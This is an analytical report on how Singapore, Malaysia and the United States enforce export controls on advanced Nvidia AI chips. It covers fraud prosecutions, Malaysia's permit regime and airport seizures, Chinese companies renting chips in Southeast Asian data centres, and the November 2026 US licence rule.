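The fraud charges fall under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which covers fraud connected with contracts for goods and services. According to Rajah & Tann's *New Penal Code Offence* (2023), a person commits the offence by "fraudulently or dishonestly" making a false representation. Hiding information that one has a legal duty to disclose also counts, as does abusing a position of trust over someone else's finances. The maximum penalty for each charge is 20 years in prison, a fine or both. Conspiring to violate US export controls carries the same maximum prison term.

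Prosecutors in the case against the Aperia executives must show that someone falsely and dishonestly told Dell, Super Micro or Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. They must also link each executive to the alleged conspiracy. They do not have to prove that the chips were restricted, that any reached China or that anyone broke American law.

Prosecutors also do not have to prove that a supplier believed the lie. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023) explains that Singapore created the offence for schemes whose victims are hard to identify, such as the LIBOR scandal, in which bankers submitted false figures to manipulate a benchmark interest rate. The false statement need not have been material either, so prosecutors can win without showing that Dell would have refused the sale if it had known the truth.

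Dishonesty will probably be the hardest part to prove. The suppliers presumably received their full price, and the law does not punish genuine business mistakes. A defendant could say that Aperia had meant to use the servers and later changed its plans, but that would be more believable for one order than for a series lasting 15 months. According to the police, Aperia was selling servers to Shi's companies for the last nine of those months. If it kept assuring manufacturers that it was the end user while making 41 sales, a change of plan would be hard to argue.

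Section 424B came into force on 28 July 2023, less than four months before the first alleged lies. Prosecutors would have had to charge an earlier scheme under the older offence of cheating, which requires proof that somebody was deceived.

### Why Singapore prosecutes the lie

Breaking American export controls is not in itself an offence under Singapore law. In November 2026 Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs restated its policy that it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", meaning controls that a country adopts alone. Singapore still expects companies to take such controls into account, and it will act against those that use fraud to get around them. Its own Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers items that Singapore has chosen to restrict.

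One reason for the policy is neutrality. Shanmugam said that Singapore hosts companies from the United States, China and Europe, and that its position on export controls applies to all its trading partners. If Singapore enforced Washington's restrictions on China, it would have trouble refusing a Chinese request to enforce Beijing's restrictions on the United States. A fraud law avoids this problem because it protects American and Chinese suppliers equally.

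Singapore also depends on trade, and checking every re-export against each foreign government's list would be slow and expensive. But Singapore can't ignore the American rules, because its companies and government want to keep buying the chips. In January 2025 US lawmakers urged the White House to impose strict licensing on countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade, told Parliament the next month that it was in Singapore's interest to secure access to leading technology and maintain an honest business environment.

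The ministers' third reason is Singapore's reputation. Banks, insurers and manufacturers use Singapore partly because they trust its paperwork, and a false end-user statement damages that trust whatever the goods are.

The policy is less neutral in practice than it sounds. Manufacturers ask who will use an AI server largely because American law makes them responsible for finding out. By punishing false answers, Singapore helps enforce the American rule, but only against buyers who lie.

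### Diversions that fraud law misses

A buyer could divert servers through Singapore without committing this kind of fraud. A company might order 100 servers and truthfully tell the manufacturer they are for its own data centre. A year later, it might receive a high offer and sell them to a trader who ships them to Shenzhen. The re-export would break American law, but the company's statement was true at the time. Prosecutors would have little to charge under section 424B unless someone lied in a later document.

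The same is true if the seller never asks who the end user is. Second-hand dealers and small distributors may ask fewer questions than Dell does, so a buyer may not have to make any statement about the end user. The law punishes silence only where there is a legal duty to disclose.

Prosecution is harder but not impossible if the seller takes part in the scheme. The American case over Super Micro's sales to a Bangkok company alleges this kind of inside help. Because section 424B does not require a deceived victim, prosecutors could still charge a buyer who gave false papers to a salesman who knew they were false, particularly if the papers were meant for the manufacturer's compliance staff. But if everyone who read the papers knew the truth, it would be hard to say whom the buyer meant to defraud.

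Geography also limits what Singapore can investigate. In March 2025 Shanmugam spoke of false representations made "within Singapore" and said the authorities had "no visibility beyond our borders". Singapore can investigate what a local company told Dell's Singapore branch, but it can't compel a warehouse operator in Johor to show where the servers went next.

Shanmugam also said that customs documents might have misstated the servers' final destination, in which case the companies would have defrauded Singapore's own agencies. Fraud charges on that basis could apply even to some buyers who told their supplier the truth. However, the fraud charges announced since then concern alleged lies to suppliers, and police have found false declarations hard to prove in their separate inquiry into Megaspeed.

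### Timing and guidance to companies

Singapore's approach can be criticized as slow and as beginning after the hardware has gone. The alleged lies started in November 2023, police made their arrests 15 months later, and the charges over the 917 servers came 21 months after the arrests. Police have announced that they seized bank funds and placed restrictions on a house, but they have not announced recovering any servers.

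The criticism that Singapore acted too slowly is only partly fair. American prosecutors say the alleged Super Micro scheme began in October 2023, but they did not bring charges until March 2026, more than a year after Singapore's first arrests. Aperia's alleged false statements and its sales to Shi's companies both ended in February 2025, probably because of the raids. Some of the later delay was outside Singapore's control because police needed records from abroad.

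The second part of the criticism is stronger. Unlike an export permit such as Malaysia's, a fraud law gives officials no routine reason to examine a shipment before it leaves. In the Aperia case they needed an anonymous tip-off, and by then the alleged scheme had been running for more than a year. Long prison sentences may deter other traders, but only if they think they will be caught.

Singapore's main preventive measure has been to advise companies. Shanmugam said that Singaporean and US agencies had held joint sessions to explain how American export controls might apply to them. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that the government was again in contact with businesses after Washington announced its new licence rule in November 2026.

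This advice helps honest traders, who may not realise that American law still applies to a server made in Taiwan and sold in Singapore. It also makes ignorance a less convincing defence, but it does little to stop deliberate diversion. If the charges are true, the Aperia executives lied about the end user because they already knew it mattered. When a reporter asked in 2025 what checks would prevent another case, Shanmugam referred the question to the trade ministry. He said existing law was adequate but did not rule out changing it if more facts emerged.

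Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November 2026 that Singapore was working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce American chip export controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). If the mechanism only speeds up requests for evidence, it would help with cases like Aperia's after the servers have left. To stop servers from leaving, customs officers would need to know which shipments contain restricted chips and have legal grounds to hold them.

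## Malaysia's permit for AI chip exports

Since 14 July 2025, anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, or moving them through it, has needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. This requirement gives Malaysian officials legal grounds to stop shipments that lack a permit. Customs officers have since announced two large seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, including one of 30 servers worth about $12 million in October 2026. Nobody has published an estimate of how much leaves without a permit.

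### Pressure from Washington

Malaysia acted under US pressure, according to *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. In March 2025, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, told the *Financial Times* that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Earlier that month, Singapore had disclosed that the servers in its fraud case had gone on to Malaysia. In June, press reports described Chinese engineers carrying hard drives of data to Malaysia to train AI models on servers there. In early July, Bloomberg reported that US officials were drafting a rule to restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

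The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the permit about ten days later. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) presents it as a way to close regulatory gaps. The statement also advises companies to meet their international obligations "to avoid any secondary sanctions on their businesses". Secondary sanctions are penalties that a country imposes on foreigners who deal with its targets, so the ministry was warning companies about American as well as Malaysian penalties. Zafrul said the next day that the authorities had found no cases of diversion.

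### What exporters have to do

The Strategic Trade Act mainly controls goods on a Strategic Items List, such as arms and nuclear equipment. MITI used section 12 of the Act to control AI chips instead of adding them to that list. Section 12 is a "catch-all" power over unlisted goods that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and it requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days before the goods move.

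The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), copies the American thresholds for total processing performance (TPP), including the main one of 4,800. It also covers servers and circuit boards containing chips that meet those thresholds. The directive does not mention US origin, so as worded it would also apply to a powerful Chinese-made chip. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) notes that this omission makes the directive broader than the ministry's press statement.

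The exporter first emails a form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat. According to MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, the exporter lists the chip model, quantity, end user, final destination and carrier on the form, and states whether the end user is a military body or under sanctions. The secretariat then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. Companies with an approved compliance programme may apply to cover several shipments at once. The rules also apply inside free-trade zones.

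A person who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit (about $2.5 million), or both. A company faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit. All of these limits are halved for unknowing violations.

An application for a permit must include a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin, so a trader who wants to send H100s lawfully from Penang to Shenzhen must show Malaysian officials an American licence. However, the form requires the US licence only "if applicable". The requirement is in tension with MITI's position that Malaysia does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally, which MITI repeated in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

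Malaysia's rule still applies when the United States relaxes its own. The law firm Wong & Partners made this point in W.Media's *Malaysia's chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban* (2025), after the United States reopened sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China. By the same reasoning, a company re-exporting an H200 from Malaysia would have to notify MITI even if it had American permission.

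### A weapons law applied to commercial chips

MITI's press statement says that all exports of these chips need a permit, but the directive requires notice only from someone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips will serve a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealing with people who do. An exporter selling servers to a Chinese shopping site could plausibly argue that it had no such suspicion.

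Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* says it is unclear whether Malaysia will enforce the directive against exports unrelated to such weapons. Customs officers seem to have done so already. They have treated the lack of a permit as enough reason to seize servers, and press reports of the seizures mention no link to weapons. But a defendant with 50 million ringgit of hardware at stake has a strong incentive to challenge this reading of the directive in court.

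The obvious remedy is to put the chips on the Strategic Items List, because listed goods need a permit whatever their intended use. MITI said in July 2025 that it was reviewing this. A year later, Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the permit requirement as licensing for "unlisted strategic goods", according to WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), so the chips had apparently still not been listed.

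### Imports, local sales and remote access

The directive covers only export, transshipment and transit, so a server can change hands several times in Malaysia before its owner has to notify MITI.

| Transaction | What MITI requires |
|---|---|
| A company imports servers for a data centre in Johor | No permit |
| It sells them to another company in Malaysia | No permit |
| A Chinese company rents them over a network | No permit |
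| The owner ships them abroad | Notice 30 days ahead, and a permit if the ministry asks for one |
| A trader flies them through Kuala Lumpur without importing them | The same notice and permit |

The directive also doesn't seem to cover a Malaysian broker who arranges a sale from Taiwan to China if the servers never enter Malaysia. The Act controls brokering only for items on the list.

The missing import record is the most serious of these gaps, because an inspector can't tell that 200 servers have left a data centre without knowing that they arrived. At the start of December 2026, about 20 months after Zafrul described Washington's request to monitor every shipment, the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip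 importers list*, 2026). He said that officials were struggling to enforce the new American rules without proper customer records (also reported in CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026).

Johari's request is reasonable, but it may yield little information about the most important years. Sales to locally owned companies needed no US licence before November 2026, so the Commerce Department may not have a complete list of earlier buyers. Nvidia and the server manufacturers would be better sources. Malaysia could also require importers to register AI servers, which it could do without the US government's cooperation.

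MITI knows who is building data centres. It planned to notify 117 approved projects of the new US requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). But a list of projects leaves out tenants such as Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, which rented space in other companies' data centres and brought in its own chips.

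### The inquiry into servers from Singapore

Malaysian police opened an investigation in April 2025, the month after Singapore's disclosure about the servers. Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail said in November 2026 that it was a response to US allegations that buyers had obtained AI chips illicitly and diverted them through Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The police are examining whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit hub and whether local companies acted as fronts. MITI leads the work, which also involves customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator.

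Saifuddin did not mention the servers from Singapore in his reported remarks. The dates and the subject suggest that the police inquiry covers them, but Malaysia has not publicly said where they went. After 19 months, the minister said only that the case was very complex and that the police had kept MITI informed.

The timing also makes the case hard to prosecute. Singapore's police say the buyers deceived their suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025. If the servers left Malaysia within a few months of being bought, they left before the July 2025 directive. Section 12 was already in the Act, but MITI had not yet applied it to AI chips, so prosecutors would need to prove a link to weapons or find a false customs declaration. They would have a much stronger case if the servers left after the directive.

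In 2025, Malaysia finished a separate inquiry into reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in the country to develop AI. It found no evidence of illicit trade, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Renting the servers would not have required a Malaysian permit.

In November 2026 MITI and customs began a wider review. Deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin told parliament that it would examine whether chips brought into Malaysia or routed through it had left lawfully (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The review includes Speedmatrix's imports. MITI has denied that it ever cleared the company and says officials' visits to the data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine monitoring. The visits show that some inspection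 takes place, but MITI has not said whether officials compared serial numbers or only walked through the building.

### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspecting cargo in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips. The shipper had declared them as electronic components. Aspalila Ag Tuah, the airport's customs director, said the servers came from one Asian country and were going to another without the necessary permit, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). She named neither country, so China is only a likely destination. Customs called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment to help with the investigation. Press reports mention no arrests.

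The October shipment resembled one that officers had stopped in the same zone on 5 June. That consignment contained 72 servers declared as computer components. Customs valued them at 52.92 million ringgit, including duties and taxes, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026). Officials again withheld the origin and destination, and would not say where the chips were made, according to BusinessToday's *Malaysian Customs Foil Attempts To Smuggle Advance Chip Worth US$13 Million* (2026).

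The October servers were worth about $410,000 each, somewhat more than an eight-chip H100 machine, which suggests recent hardware. The June servers came to only about $180,000 each, even with taxes. They probably held older chips or fewer of them, unless the shipper understated the price.

Aspalila linked both shipments to one syndicate, which she said was behind at least five smuggling attempts. She put the total value of the chips seized at more than 100 million ringgit, which Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* gives as about $25 million. The June and October seizures alone add up to about 102 million ringgit, so either the others were very small or "more than 100 million" is a rough figure.

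According to customs, the syndicate routed the servers through Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the next leg. American prosecutors had already alleged a similar route in August 2025, when they charged two Chinese citizens with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from California to China through freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore.

Both Malaysian seizures involved goods that arrived by air and were due to leave again without entering the local market. Singapore's case raises a different problem, that a company may import servers for a data centre and export them later. Malaysian customs has announced no comparable seizure of servers that had first entered the country for use there, nor any at a seaport or land border.

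### How well the permit works

One argument for the permit is that it gives Malaysia a specific legal reason to hold a shipment of AI servers, which few of its neighbours have. If the October shipment had arrived before the permit took effect in July 2025, officers could have charged someone over the false declaration, but they would have had more trouble objecting to the servers themselves. The president of the country's semiconductor industry association said that the permit confirmed Malaysia's role as a trusted hub, according to Khoo Mohd Sani in *AI Chip Trade Permit Ensures Malaysia's Compliance, Credibility*. The president said this the day after the permit took effect, before it had a record to judge.

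Critics can reply that the two seizures totaled only 102 servers. Singapore's police say Shi Bingzhe's companies alone acquired 917, and American prosecutors allege that a Bangkok buyer helped divert at least $510 million of servers within a few weeks, about 20 times the value of everything Malaysia says it has seized from the syndicate. The permit also depends on exporters declaring their shipments honestly. A smuggler will not notify MITI 30 days in advance, and a customs computer will not flag a server declared as a component.

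The second objection applies to nearly every export control, and the seizures show that inspectors can detect falsely labelled shipments. The penalty for being caught is a more serious weakness. Suppose a smuggler earns 50% on each shipment that gets through and loses the full value of any that customs seizes. Smuggling is then profitable unless customs catches at least one shipment in three. For a shipment the size of October's, adding the maximum company fine lowers that threshold only to about one in four. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but officials would have to identify and convict the people who organised the shipment, and they have not announced doing so.

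Two seizures in a year could mean that the permit deters most smugglers or that officers miss most smuggled chips, so the count doesn't show whether the permit works. MITI's statements of July 2025 and November 2026 give no figures for applications, permits or refusals. Publishing these by destination would show whether honest exporters use the system and whether officials ever refuse a permit. If Malaysian factories export many AI servers but almost nobody has applied, the rule is not working even for lawful trade.

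Customs could also open a random sample of consignments declared as computer parts. If officers checked 500 and found no hidden AI servers, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of such consignments contained any. Seizures based on tip-offs cannot provide such an estimate, because nobody knows how many similar shipments were never reported.

To track servers that enter Malaysia and leave later, MITI would need to register imports by serial number and regularly check the data centres. It could publish how many servers were imported, found and lawfully exported without naming the companies. The number of imported servers that were neither found nor lawfully exported would be the best available measure of the exports that the permit fails to stop.

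## Chinese companies that rent chips in Southeast Asia

In 2025, a Chinese company could use restricted Nvidia chips without smuggling them by renting them in a Malaysian, Thai or Indonesian data centre, sending its data there and retrieving the results. US law generally allowed this until November 2026. Some of the rental deals are as large as anything in the smuggling cases.

### Why renting was legal

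A developer in Shanghai can log in to a server in Johor and use it without the server moving or changing owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not consider selling cloud computing to be an export, as CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains.

This position is older than the controls on AI chips. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces it to a series of BIS advisory opinions, each applying the rules to particular facts. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company renting out computing capacity is not the exporter of the data its customers produce. In 2014 it added that customers who run software on a provider's servers without downloading it have not received an export. Neither opinion addressed a foreign rival's access to scarce hardware, which became an issue only after October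 2022, when Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips but could still use them elsewhere.

The ownership test for chip purchases applied to Chinese-headquartered buyers even in Malaysia or Singapore, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* notes. A Chinese company could therefore rent a server in Johor that it could not buy for its own data centre there.

| Transaction before November 2026 | US licence |
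|---|---|
| A Malaysian-owned company buys H100 servers for a data centre in Johor | Not needed |
| It rents them over a network to a company in Shanghai | Generally not needed |
| It does so knowing that the tenant is training a model for military intelligence | May be needed |
| The Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary buys the servers | Needed |
| The Malaysian owner ships the servers to Shanghai | Needed |

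The military exception comes from BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It also covers American citizens and companies that knowingly support such training. BIS added that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if the company had not broken any rules.

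The exception is hard to apply because it depends on what the data-centre operator knows. The operator can see how many chips a tenant uses and for how long, but usually not what the tenant's model is for. The tenant may not know either, because a general-purpose model can both answer customer complaints and summarise intercepted messages. Its developer can truthfully describe it as commercial.

Congress has tried to give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had not voted on it by the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

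### Indosat and INF Tech

One of the best-documented rentals involves the Shanghai startup INF Tech and servers in Jakarta. *The Wall Street Journal* traced the deal, and Tom's Hardware summarises its findings in *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so Indosat got 2,304 chips at roughly $43,000 each. The racks were in place at its Jakarta site by October 2025.

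Aivres found the customer, INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health care. Indosat bought the servers after INF Tech signed a contract to use them. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Representatives of the university reportedly took part in the contract negotiations.

On these facts, no step required a US licence. Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States. Aivres could supply Indosat without a licence because, at the time, a sale to a company in Indonesia needed one only if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Indosat supplied INF Tech with computing time rather than chips. If INF Tech had bought the same racks and put them in the same building, Aivres would have needed a licence.

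Aivres's parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, which the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on Chinese military supercomputers, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. But the ownership test for AI chips applies to the buyer, and Aivres was the seller, so Inspur's stake did not change the result.

INF Tech says it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said foreign customers face the same regulation whether they are American or Chinese, and that Indosat supports those that clear it. Nvidia said its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received the hardware.

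PC Gamer says the chips made their way to China, but they were in Jakarta. The error makes a lawful rental look like smuggling. The deal gave a Chinese company the use of 2,304 Blackwell chips, but they should not be counted among the chips that entered China.

This cluster is modest by the standards of AI companies and probably draws about 4 MW. But its combined total processing performance (TPP) is roughly 90 million, far above the 12 million at which data centres serving Chinese companies need a licence under the November 2026 rule, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

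### ByteDance, Alibaba and the hard drives

Much larger Chinese companies also rent in the region. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres by late 2025, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a *Financial Times* story carried by The Irish Times. The companies typically leased capacity from non-Chinese owners. People with direct knowledge said offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict sales of the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia made for China.

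ByteDance's biggest reported deal is with Aolani Cloud, which operates in Malaysia. In March 2026, Reuters (Tanna and Christy), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported a plan to install about 500 Blackwell systems there, containing about 36,000 B200 chips. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, about as much as the Bangkok buyer in the Super Micro case spent in two years. Aolani had about $100 million of hardware at the time. ByteDance reportedly wanted the new capacity for research outside China and to serve customers around the world.

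Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

Chinese companies own facilities in the region too. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have set up cloud computing zones in Thailand, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), and TikTok plans the country's largest data-centre investment. But their suppliers needed a US licence to provide these facilities with restricted chips.

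A company that rents chips abroad also has to get its training data to them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data for building AI models on Nvidia servers, and planned to bring the finished models home, according to an AFP story published by Fortune (2025). Carrying the data may have been faster than sending it online, because 100 terabytes takes more than nine days to send over a one-gigabit connection, while a flight from Beijing takes about six hours. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June that it was verifying the reports.

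Export controls are harder to apply when the engineers return to China with a trained model, which is a file they can keep using after the lease ends. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some closed models, but BIS never enforced it.

### How renting affects smuggling

Renting should reduce demand for smuggled chips, particularly if it is cheaper. If an eight-chip H100 server costs $300,000 and lasts four years, each chip costs $1.07 per hour, before power and staff. A smuggler's 50% markup would raise that to about $1.60. A data center operator in Johor could charge less than that and still make a good profit, and the customer would not risk losing the shipment to customs.

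It's difficult to show that renting chips abroad has reduced smuggling. Offshore training grew after April 2025, but prosecutors allege that the largest known burst of smuggling came in the same weeks, when at least $510 million of Super Micro servers went to China. The tighter H20 rules may have pushed buyers towards both renting and smuggling. Alibaba rents chips abroad, according to the Bloomberg story in The Star, and anonymous sources also named it as a customer for the diverted servers. Alibaba denies this. If the sources are right, renting did not meet all of its demand.

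Some work also has to stay in China. Chinese technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so a model customised with a local client's records must be trained there. Universities with defence ties have their own reasons to avoid renting chips abroad. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The number is tiny, but the purchases suggest that renting may be least effective at reducing demand among the users that most concern US officials.

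Renting can also make diversion easier to hide, because it gives a little-known local company a legitimate reason to order thousands of chips, and a dishonest company can claim the same reason. Aolani was founded in late 2023, has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and planned to buy about 25 times as much hardware as it had. Its sources of funding are not entirely clear. Several of these facts resemble the warning signs in BIS guidance, but a contract with ByteDance would explain the order. Aolani says it follows all export rules and aims to serve several companies across Asia and beyond.

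The source of the money matters because a long lease can closely resemble ownership. If a Chinese tenant pays in advance for an entire cluster and uses it until the chips are obsolete, the local company may be the owner in little more than name. But the US test depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and a customer doesn't count as a parent no matter how much it pays. C4ADS ran into a related problem with Megaspeed, whose network of ultimate owners may have ties to China.

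The lease would be more useful in such cases than a company register, which will not settle them. The lease should show who may sell or move the servers, who bears the loss if they burn, and who keeps them when it ends. If the Chinese tenant has all these rights and bears that loss, the seller has probably supplied a Chinese company.

A tenant that is actively using rented servers offers some protection against diversion. If Indosat's racks left Jakarta, INF Tech would notice within minutes that its computers had stopped responding. An honest tenant has good reason to complain, so servers are at greater risk before a lease starts or after it ends. Officials checking whether rented chips are still in place could start by asking for usage logs.

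### The argument over renting

Nvidia defends these rentals mainly on commercial and strategic grounds. When the Aolani plan became public, a spokesperson said that export rules allow clouds outside the controlled countries "by design", and that winning their business would bring tens of billions of dollars to the United States. In November 2026 the company argued that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide." The reasoning is that if Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software, Chinese chipmakers lose customers and the experience they would gain from serving them.

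Supporters of renting can add that the chips remain open to monitoring. They are in a known building, their owner answers to a government that cooperates with Washington, and Nvidia says it reviews every cloud partner before approving it. The owner can also cut off a tenant's access, which nobody can do when the server is in Shenzhen.

Critics reply that the computing power matters more than where the chips are. Representative Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, said that export controls are "only as strong as the weakest link" (Lawler (2026), in *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House*). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that American chips in data centres outside China were helping the Chinese Communist Party pursue its AI ambitions. Critics of the INF Tech deal add that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to help the state, whatever its current business.

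The critics have a stronger case when the tenant is training a model than when it is running one. Ending a lease stops a service that depends on the rented chips, but the tenant keeps any model it has already trained. Chinese companies increasingly run their models on Chinese chips but prefer Nvidia's for training, according to The Irish Times. They can therefore rent American chips for training and run the finished models on Chinese ones. Anyone, including the Chinese military, can also download versions of Alibaba's Qwen model for free, so screening the tenant does little to control who benefits.

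Nvidia's argument about competition is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek was training its models in China in 2025 and working with Huawei on the next generation of Chinese chips. An industry insider told Yicai Global in November 2026 that China would build new computing centres with domestic servers even if progress was slower and returns lower. Ending the rentals would therefore set back Chinese developers now, but it would also give Huawei customers it might not otherwise have won. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how quickly Chinese chips improve, which neither side can predict.

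An operator may know who its tenant is without telling anyone else, which weakens the claim about visibility. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) required exporters to give BIS a list of remote users in China and several other countries. An operator in Johor had no general duty to provide such a list, even for Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200.

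Nvidia began tightening its own checks before the November rule. By July 2026 it had cut its list of approved Asian customers by more than half and introduced tougher vetting in Singapore and Malaysia, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). It then reportedly told cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies under new contracts (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this.

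Such a cap would stop a new partner from working only for ByteDance. But if it applied to capacity, the owner of 36,000 chips could still rent more than 17,000 of them to Chinese companies, over seven times as many as INF Tech got in Jakarta. Nvidia's sales staff reportedly gave the instruction verbally, which would make it hard for anyone outside the company to check whether partners were following it.

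## The US licence rule of November 2026 and the halt in shipments

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. They also need one to supply data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A week after the rule took effect, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Washington had twice before planned to require licences for sales to locally owned companies in the region, but it never enforced the first plan and never issued the second.

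### The AI Diffusion Rule and the July 2025 draft

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in 18 close allies would have been largely exempt, while exports to China and other embargoed countries would have stayed blocked. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were in the middle tier. Each country in that tier could generally have received 790 million points of total processing performance (TPP), or about 50,000 H100 chips, from 2025 to 2027. Small buyers could have imported up to about 1,700 H100s a year on top of this.

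The Bangkok buyer in the Super Micro case bought about $2.5 billion of servers in two years. If they were all H100 machines, they totalled roughly 1 billion TPP, more than the Diffusion Rule's three-year allowance for the whole of Thailand. Under that rule, officials could hardly have missed orders that large.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally did not have to comply until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

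The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and lawyers could not be sure which parts still applied. At the end of May 2026, BIS had to confirm that sellers still needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*).

The second attempt was narrower. In early July 2025 Bloomberg described a draft rule that would have required licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. American companies and those from a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping there without a licence for a few months. Other exemptions would have protected chipmakers that use factories in the region for packaging.

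The Commerce Department never issued the draft and gave no public reason. Malaysia and Thailand were both negotiating tariffs with Washington that month, and the White House was preparing a programme to promote exports of American AI technology. Malaysia also announced its own export permit about ten days after the Bloomberg story, which weakened the case for targeting it. Any of these might explain why the draft stalled, but officials have not confirmed any of them. The draft would not have covered Indonesia, where the servers that INF Tech rents arrived by October 2025.

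### A rule that BIS did not write

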